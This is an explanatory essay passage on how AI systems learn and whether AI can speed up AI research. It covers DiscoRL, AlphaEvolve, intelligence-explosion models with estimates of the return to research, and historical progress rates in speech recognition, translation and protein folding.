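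ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test of this ability. Its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, which seemed to support Sutton. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the foundation's common software for connecting models to the games.

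The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% from a harness with features OpenAI had designed for managing context. Both tests used the same model, so better handling of what it had already seen raised the score by 37 points. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn a new game, and that its performance depends heavily on how it stores its experience.

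The scores don't measure how well such a model would do after months in a job. A game is short enough for a model to keep a record of most of what happened. An agent that produces 100,000 tokens of experience a day would fill a context of 2 million in 20 days, and would then have to summarise, search or discard its records. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% also came from new models, which engineers trained in the usual way. Each model learned during its games, but none became a better learner by playing. Dupoux and colleagues could fairly say that the most important learning was still outsourced to engineers.

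Notes also can't recover information that an encoder discards. A JEPA's encoder may learn to ignore the colour of a robot's surroundings. If colour later becomes important, the encoder's weights have to change, because the rest of the system never receives that information. Language models lose less in this way because they receive the text itself, but they can still interpret it only with the features they learned in training. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger if he is claiming that fixed weights can't form new features for a changing world.

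### Changing weights during use

Some recent methods do change the weights. SEAL trains a model on material the model writes itself, but each update requires a separate round of training. Reinforcement learning can also update a network from each new sample and then discard the sample. This used to be unstable, which is why most systems store and replay their experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* introduces a family of algorithms, called stream-x, to overcome this instability. If they also work on harder tasks, they would suit a robot with little memory or power.

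For language models, the best-known recent proposal is Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in 2025. They treat a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their model, Hope, changes some weights quickly as it reads and others more slowly, so that new information needn't overwrite everything older. With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a transformer of the same size. But Titans, an earlier design by some of the same researchers that also changes weights as it reads, scored almost as well, so the extra speeds added little on these tests.

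The tests consist mostly of short questions, but an agent at work has to remember things for months. A more useful comparison would be to give two copies of a model the same job for half a year, with one keeping notes and the other changing its weights, and count how often each repeats a mistake. Researchers would also have to test the second copy on everything it could do at the start, to see whether it had forgotten anything.

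## DiscoRL and automated AI research: machines that improve learning methods

Continual backpropagation, the stream-x algorithms and Hope all change how a network learns, but people invented all of them. The learning procedure is the last of the five things that people supply, and in nearly every system so far they have designed all of it. SEAL is a partial exception because it chose a few of its own settings. Two Google DeepMind projects from 2025 gave machines a larger part in this work. DiscoRL searched for a new reinforcement-learning rule, and AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs, including some that Google uses to train language models. If machines can improve the methods that produce machines, each advance in AI could help produce the next.

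### A network that sets the targets

AlphaGo Zero learned by moving its predictions towards two targets that DeepMind's researchers had chosen, the game's result and the move probabilities from its search. In DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in Nature, a separate neural network called the meta-network produces the targets. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards.

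The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Training improves them in a loop:

1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own game, and they all learn from targets set by the same meta-network.
2. The system estimates how much reward the agents earn after learning.
3. It works backwards through the agents' updates to find how a slight change in each of the meta-network's weights would have changed that reward.
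4. It adjusts the meta-network to raise the reward, and the agents go on learning under the new version.

Researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

A rule with a single adjustable number, η, shows how the third step works. Suppose an agent has one weight, w = 1, and its score is −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. Its experience gives a signal of 2, and the rule changes w by η times the signal. With η = 0.2, w becomes 1.4 and the score is −2.56. The slope of the score with respect to w is −2 × (1.4 − 3) = 3.2. Each unit of η moves w by 2, so the slope with respect to η is 6.4. A step of 0.05 times this slope raises η to 0.52. A new agent that starts at w = 1 now reaches 2.04 in one update and scores −0.92. In this example, adjusting η only tunes the learning rate. DiscoRL adjusts a whole network, so it can also change what agents learn.

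DiscoRL can even change what its agents predict. Designers usually have an agent predict its future reward. DiscoRL's agents also output predictions with no assigned meaning, which acquire meaning from the targets the meta-network sets. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, while others anticipated how varied the agent's choices would soon be. An earlier DeepMind system had also learned its own substitute for predicted reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained that system only on toy problems, but its rule still achieved what they called "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

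### How good is the discovered rule?

Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a blog summary of the Nature article, reports that it scored 13.86, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. It equals 1,386% on the scale used for MuZero, but MuZero's 2,041% was a median, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

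The agents in that test were new, but the games had been used to train the rule, so unseen games are a better test. Disco57 also worked in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and in the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. Oh and colleagues then added both collections to the training games, producing a stronger rule, Disco103. They tried it on a survival game (Crafter), a dungeon game (NetHack) and box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban). Across the benchmarks, they describe DiscoRL as better than or competitive with the best existing methods. The rule improved as they added more games, more varied games and more experience, much as Sutton would expect.

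An independent test gave more mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used the released Disco103 rule to train small networks on six tasks and compared it with DQN, a well-known hand-designed method. DQN had the higher average score on four tasks, including a lunar-landing simulation (188 against 94). Disco103 scored higher on the other two, including the Atari game Qbert (874 against 409). The agents read the games' memory instead of the screen and had 4 million steps to learn, while the published Atari evaluation allowed 200 million. The test therefore doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, but someone training a small network on little experience can't assume the discovered rule is better. It is also unclear how well the rule would work with teammates that are learning too, a question that *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises.

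Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips for 60 hours, or about 14 years on one core. That is a lot of computation for one learning rule, but anyone can now use the rule without repeating the search.

People still designed the networks, chose the games and their rewards, and wrote the procedure that trains the meta-network. Gaspard tried to replace the human-made games with random neural networks that act as games. After 225 million steps, agents trained with his learning rule did better than agents trained with the untrained version on all 26 games tested, but they still scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. This was one run with a small budget, so it is early evidence that a machine could supply the games too.

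DiscoRL passes the first test of the feedback claim, because a machine found a learning method that works on tasks it wasn't developed for. The agents that Disco103 trains play games and don't design learning rules, so DiscoRL doesn't address the second test, which is whether the improved system finds the next improvement sooner.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes, a test selects

AlphaEvolve can improve the training of the Google Gemini models it depends on. A user gives it a description of the problem and a simple starting program (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The user typically also supplies an evaluator, which scores every candidate program (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle that resembles evolution. It puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt, and Gemini proposes changes to them. The evaluator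 runs and scores the new programs, and a database stores them for later prompts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of Gemini's core routines 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The system also found a program for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

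The training result is a real but small example of feedback, in which Gemini helped speed up its own training. If a 23% faster routine saves only 1% of total training time, the routine must have taken about 5% of that time, because 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01. Even making it infinitely fast would save only that 5%. For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year. At that rate, ordinary progress saves another 1% about every three days.

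The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design its next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. These are a company's figures for results it chose to publish, so we can't tell much from them about how often the system fails.

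People also had to do new work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The method also needs a test that a computer can run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take more resources to check.

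### The intelligence-explosion argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for feedback in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

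Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine may be able to design a better one, but the improvements could get smaller or take longer. For instance, Eurisko's heuristics for making heuristics stopped being productive, although Eurisko was far less capable than the ultraintelligent machine Good described.

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how such progress would go. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work might be enough for one project to build an AI that could rewrite itself and rapidly pull ahead of everyone else. One of his arguments was that fairly modest changes to the brain during the evolution from apelike ancestors to people had produced an enormous gain in ability.

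Hanson replied that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the huge stock of knowledge and methods it has accumulated, and much less from a few insights into its design. He pointed out that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people. If AI is similar, projects will buy, copy and share most of what they need, so no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world. This view explains his sympathy for Cyc.

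Yudkowsky later took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple program had overtaken centuries of accumulated Go knowledge in days. Hanson answered that simple methods often do well on a single narrow task, and that this doesn't make general intelligence simple.

Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson said, and most of it came from millions of people. But Hanson had also dismissed the idea that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence, and models have learned far more of that content through one general training method than his view suggested. Several companies have stayed close to the frontier, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. However, none has yet had an AI that could do all of the company's research, so the main part of Yudkowsky's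 prediction remains untested.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon restated the case for an intelligence explosion in 2012 and listed advantages that a machine would have over a human researcher. It could run on more or faster hardware, copy itself, and edit its own design. Copying makes Good's argument less dependent on a single brilliant machine, because a million copies of a machine as capable as an ordinary researcher would also do a great deal of research. Muehlhauser and Salamon recognised that easy discoveries might run out, which could delay the first such machine. A shortage of easy discoveries could also stop an explosion after it starts, and a simple model shows when it would.

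### A model of the feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use this model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware, so progress can come only from better software. Let R be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of the software. The model assumes

S = R^r

Doubling the total research quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only about 41% if r is 0.5. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the speed of research is proportional to S.

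Now suppose that R has just doubled. Doubling it again takes twice as much research, but the researchers work 2^r times as fast, so it takes

2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the previous doubling. At r = 1.2 this is 0.87. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds about 7.7 years, however many doublings there are. At r = 0.7 the ratio is 1.23, so the doublings take 12 months, 14.8 months, 18.2 months and longer. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

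The model's prediction of unlimited progress in a finite time can't be literally true. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to eventually lower r, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson measure progress in doublings of software efficiency, and at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. They think this gain may be similar to AI's recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined, so even a "fizzle" could be hard to manage.

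### How weak are the estimates of r?

Eth and Davidson report estimates by Epoch AI for several fields. The last column applies the formula above.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Time for each doubling of research, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.93 |
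| Boolean satisfiability (finding true/false values that satisfy a formula) | 3.5 | 0.18 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90% range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, so each doubling could take anywhere from 15% more time than the one before to 62% less. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also find estimates on both sides of 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and warn that these estimates rely on very imperfect measures of research and results. For example, Epoch AI's vision estimate measures research by the number of researchers, so it misses any change in their average ability.

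Better counting wouldn't fix another problem, which is that computers improved throughout the periods studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for fixed hardware. At 0.5 each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and at 2 it takes half as long, so their range includes both a slowdown and an explosion.

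They reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Training time is another possible bottleneck, since a new model can take months to train. But if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model.

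These replies are weaker if new algorithms help only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A measures the algorithms and T is the training computation. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Beyond that point, even a brilliant automated researcher could not increase capability without more chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them, since they expected computation to keep growing.

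Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a similar model in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* to estimate how many years of AI progress such an explosion would compress into less than one. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

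### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that AI companies have published on automated AI research. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic researchers estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

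All these figures are consistent with faster AI progress, but none measures it directly. Lines of code can increase because the code is longer than it needs to be. OpenAI's figure measures research inputs, not results, and a share that has risen a hundredfold could still be small. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. Models have improved a lot since then, but METR's 2026 survey of technical workers still gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, lower than Anthropic's.

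Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, asked whether such gains are enough for self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep getting faster even without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** The efficiency of algorithms and the total research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so a 1% rise in effort goes with a 1% rise in efficiency. The return is therefore about 1. It plays the same role as r.
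- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much an extra point on the index adds to research effort, and almost nobody has measured it.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. With the first two values, each extra point has to add at least 1/6.5 ≈ 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

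To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. For the gain to average 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

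The true gain is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate it and because engineers' work is only part of research. But 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. At 9% a point, the other two quantities multiply to about 0.56, so a return of 1.8, which is within Eth and Davidson's range, would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation is useful for tracking the loop, but it can't rule out a change soon.

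It also leaves out the money AI brings in. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, and those produce better models. This loop could speed up progress even if AI did no research, although power shortages, local opposition to data centres or a lack of investment could slow it.

Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computation (hardware and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Such a system might not speed up progress much if ideas became harder to find as fast as the system improved.

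### Automated research doesn't require learning without human data

Language models, which learned from human text, now do more AI research than any other AI systems. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's programs, and Claude and OpenAI's models write much of their own companies' code. The r model depends only on how good the automated researchers are and how many the hardware can run, not on how they learned. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with systems that Sutton considers a poor route to general intelligence. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, can't do any AI research.

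Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore doesn't show that machines must learn without human knowledge. It does support the weaker claim that learned representations are useful for building AI research assistants, since nobody has built a comparable assistant from hand-written features.

Automated research by models trained on human text could still produce the systems that Sutton wants, and those systems could then replace the models. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI may first get better at narrow, easily checked research, such as raising benchmark scores, while remaining worse at major breakthroughs. They add that a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark might still discover algorithms that learn from much less data and keep updating their weights during use.

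## Whether progress sped up where learned representations replaced hand-built ones

The AI systems that now help most with AI research all learned their own features. If learned features also make progress faster, a field's yearly results should improve faster after it switches to them. Speech recognition, machine translation and protein structure prediction are good tests of this, because researchers in each field used much the same measure before and after the switch.

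### Speech recognition

Speech researchers measure a system's word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a person says 100 words and the system gets five wrong, misses two and adds one, its word error rate is 8%. The best-known test is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations.

Until about 2011, the leading speech recognition systems used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of states, each a short piece of a sound in a particular context. Sums of bell curves, called Gaussian mixtures, estimated how well the audio matched each state. Deep networks then replaced the Gaussian mixtures. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) compares the two methods after training on the same 309 hours of speech. The Gaussian system had an error rate of 23.6% and the deep network 17.0%,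 which is 28% lower.

The deep network kept the Markov model and its states. It also took its training targets from the older system, which had assigned a state to each moment of the recordings. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still describes a strong Gaussian system as helpful for producing these targets. In a blog post on the bitter lesson, Nottingham credits wav2vec 2.0 (2020) with replacing hand-designed audio features and the Markov model.

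IBM's paper gives the Switchboard error rate as 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reached 5.5% and wrote that the rate had been 14% "just a few years ago". If that means about 2012, the error fell by 15% a year from 1995 to 2000, by under 3% a year from 2000 to 2012, and by 17% a year from 2012 to 2017. Progress after the switch to learned representations was therefore much faster than in the decade before, but only slightly faster than in the late 1990s.

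By then the Switchboard test was close to its limit, and a good part of the remaining error came from mistakes in the official transcripts. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected those mistakes and changed the scoring, which brought the record word error rate down to 2.3%.

### Machine translation

Translation researchers had moved away from hand-written grammar long before 2016. Their statistical systems counted phrases in human translations and stored them in a table, so learned features replaced counted phrases. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

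In a 2016 talk, Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh compared several years of English–German translation systems on one test. The best statistical system's score rose from 20.3 points in 2013 to 22.1 in 2016, or 0.6 points a year, while the best neural system's score rose from 18.9 to 24.7 in one year. On another English–German test, Google's neural system scored 24.6 in 2016, the first transformer 28.4 in 2017, and a Facebook system 35.0 in 2018, a gain of about 5 points a year. But Facebook trained its system on more than 200 million extra sentences with machine-made translations, so the last gain came partly from more data.

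Saphra and colleagues write that, as with Google's 2005 system, each equal gain in BLEU still required roughly doubling the training data. They add that BLEU may have favoured phrase-based systems, in which case it understates what the switch to learned representations achieved.

The neural systems kept a hand-designed search for the best output sentence, and most used a fixed tokenizer. They still learned from human translations.

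### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 30, 55, 75 and 90, the score is 62.5.

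Researchers used to rank candidate protein shapes with hand-written energy functions, which added up terms for electric charge, hydrogen bonds and other forces. In the hardest category of the CASP prediction contest, where no similar structure is known, the winners' typical scores stayed at about 40 or below for the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, gains of about 10 and then 14 points a year. But some teams had already used deep networks in 2016, so the switch wasn't completely sudden.

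Nottingham writes that computation and scale "obliterated forty years of structural bioinformatics craftsmanship". This is about right for the energy functions, but AlphaFold 2 kept a great deal of what biologists knew:

- It searches databases for related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape.
- It can start from known structures of similar proteins.
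- It processes distances in triangles, since if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C.
- It uses standard bond lengths and angles, and turning the whole protein doesn't change its prediction.
- An optional last step removes clashes between atoms with a hand-written energy function.

AlphaFold 2 trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, which holds decades of laboratory measurements. It is therefore better evidence for combining learned features with expert knowledge than for learning without that knowledge.

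### Why a jump doesn't prove a faster rate

| Field | Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | word error rate | falls 15% a year, 1995–2000; under 3% a year, 2000–2012 | falls 17% a year, 2012–2017 |
| Translation | BLEU | rises 0.6 points a year, 2013–2016 | rises about 5 points a year, 2016–2018 (different test) |
| Proteins | GDT, hardest category | little change, 2006–2016 | rises about 10 points a year, 2016–2018, then 14, 2018–2020 |

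All three fields sped up, but the one-time jump described in the bottleneck claim can produce figures like these. If a score rises by 2 points a year, then by 10 in the year of the switch, then by 2 a year again, its average gain over the five years starting with the switch is 18/5 = 3.6 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate.

Speech recognition is the best evidence against this explanation. Its error rate was still falling by 17% a year between 2015 and 2017, well after the switch, just as ImageNet's kept falling for years after AlexNet. But none of the three records shows a permanently faster rate of progress. Performance on Switchboard and in CASP's hardest category was close to its ceiling within a few years, and the translation figures cover only two years after the switch.

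Computation and data are a bigger problem for the comparison, because both grew while learned representations were replacing hand-built ones. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) credits the progress of the 2010s to data, faster graphics processors and better algorithms together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that in recent years the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the size of training datasets 2.5-fold.

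The 309-hour speech comparison controls for data, so its 28% is good evidence of a jump. It doesn't show how much of the later progress the older method would have made with more speech data and faster computers. To find out, researchers would have to keep training the older method with each year's data and computers, which they rarely do once another method has outperformed it.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

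Another way to separate better methods from more computation is to estimate algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Nearly all the models in the estimates below already learned their own features, so the estimates measure how fast learning systems improve, but not how much faster they improve than hand-built ones would have.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula for a model's loss,

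L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make N and D worth more each year, and fitted the yearly gain to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. A training run that needed 1,000 units of computation would need about 138 two years later. Even so, the growth in computation had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

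The 95% range was 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gives a much wider 90% range of about 2 to 22 months. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that if developers decide how much computation to use partly according to how good their algorithms are, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate accepts that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

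*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one ability score so that it can include newer models. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with computation alone, and attributes the rest of the rise to better methods. With computation held fixed, better methods added 0.297 to the score each year, while multiplying computation by e (about 2.72) added 0.168. A year of better methods therefore raised the score as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. This estimate depends heavily on the model family, with two families giving 4- and 5-fold and the third giving 20-fold.

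The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. It estimates that the computation later developers need to match an earlier model's score falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's output. The data are also very thin, and the fitted rate is about 30,000-fold a year for models scoring at least 45 on the chosen index but only 2-fold for those scoring at least 50. The paper's overall forecast is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

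### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with old and new methods. The baseline is the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer. At small scale, the tested changes together cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with other researchers' estimates for untested changes added, the total gain is less than 100-fold, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

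They attribute most of this gap to scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that, at 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing model size and the amount of text reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes combined by 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

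If they are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions is a few inventions that help more as computation grows. Their measure of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. If developers stopped inventing and only trained ever larger transformers, the algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

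The extrapolation is very long because the largest LSTM had only about 20 million weights. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates only a 10- to 50-fold saving from the transformer at large scale. But if the general pattern holds, it supports Sutton's scaling claim among systems that already learn, since a better learning design gains more from each extra unit of computation.

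Some of the measured progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models using each year's public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text raised training efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes raised it by 3.7. Together they raised it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains. Much of the gain from data came from choosing web pages more carefully, a process people still organise even when a trained classifier does the sorting. Larger models may gain less from this.

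| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | formula fitted to 231 language models | about 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined benchmark score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | least computation needed to match an earlier score | 16- to 60-fold | forecast of 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | training experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | depends on the scale and baseline |
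| Dwarkesh Podcast | small models, with each year's recipes and text | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds an estimate based on what developers charge to run open models of equal ability. After removing the effect of better hardware, prices fell 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. A few-fold a year seems likely for new models at the frontier, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the rate is rising. By the 2024 estimate, the knowledge of Go that David Wu built into KataGo was worth about a year of ordinary progress.

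### The overall rate since 2023

For users, the total matters more than its sources. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the 2025 ability score as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1 and its ability is 1 unit higher, it scores 73%. Since many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place an easy old benchmark and a hard new one on one scale.

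GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The frontier therefore rose by about 9 points a year over the first 21 months and 14 points a year over the next 21. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in data up to late 2025, with the rate of progress nearly doubling after April 2024. However, in tests on artificial data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

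They think reasoning models such as o1, which use reinforcement learning, probably caused the faster progress. The fitted change came several months before those models appeared, so the timing doesn't match exactly. If their explanation is right, it is some evidence that learning from attempts speeds up progress. It isn't evidence about replacing hand-built features, because the models before April 2024 also learned their features.

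### How much less data does a child need?

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, so models may have a lot of room to learn more efficiently. At its launch, the BabyLM challenge used an estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The model behind R1-Zero was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by 12.

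BabyLM invites researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), BabyLM has both an engineering aim, to find methods that need less data, and a scientific one. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

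The results show that models trained on little text can do well on the challenge's tests, many of which are about grammar. The organisers reported that the 2023 winner outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the rules and the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track among systems judged on language tasks. That system learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid as training went on. The rules allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on computation.

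That last rule matters because the organisers found in 2024 that entries using more computation generally did better, so some of the savings in data come from extra computation. No entry in that year's text-and-image track beat the organisers' baselines, so adding images hasn't yet given models whatever children get from seeing the world.

The largest models also show little sign of closing the gap. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. Ho and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier study of image recognition, which found that most algorithmic progress had saved computation rather than data.

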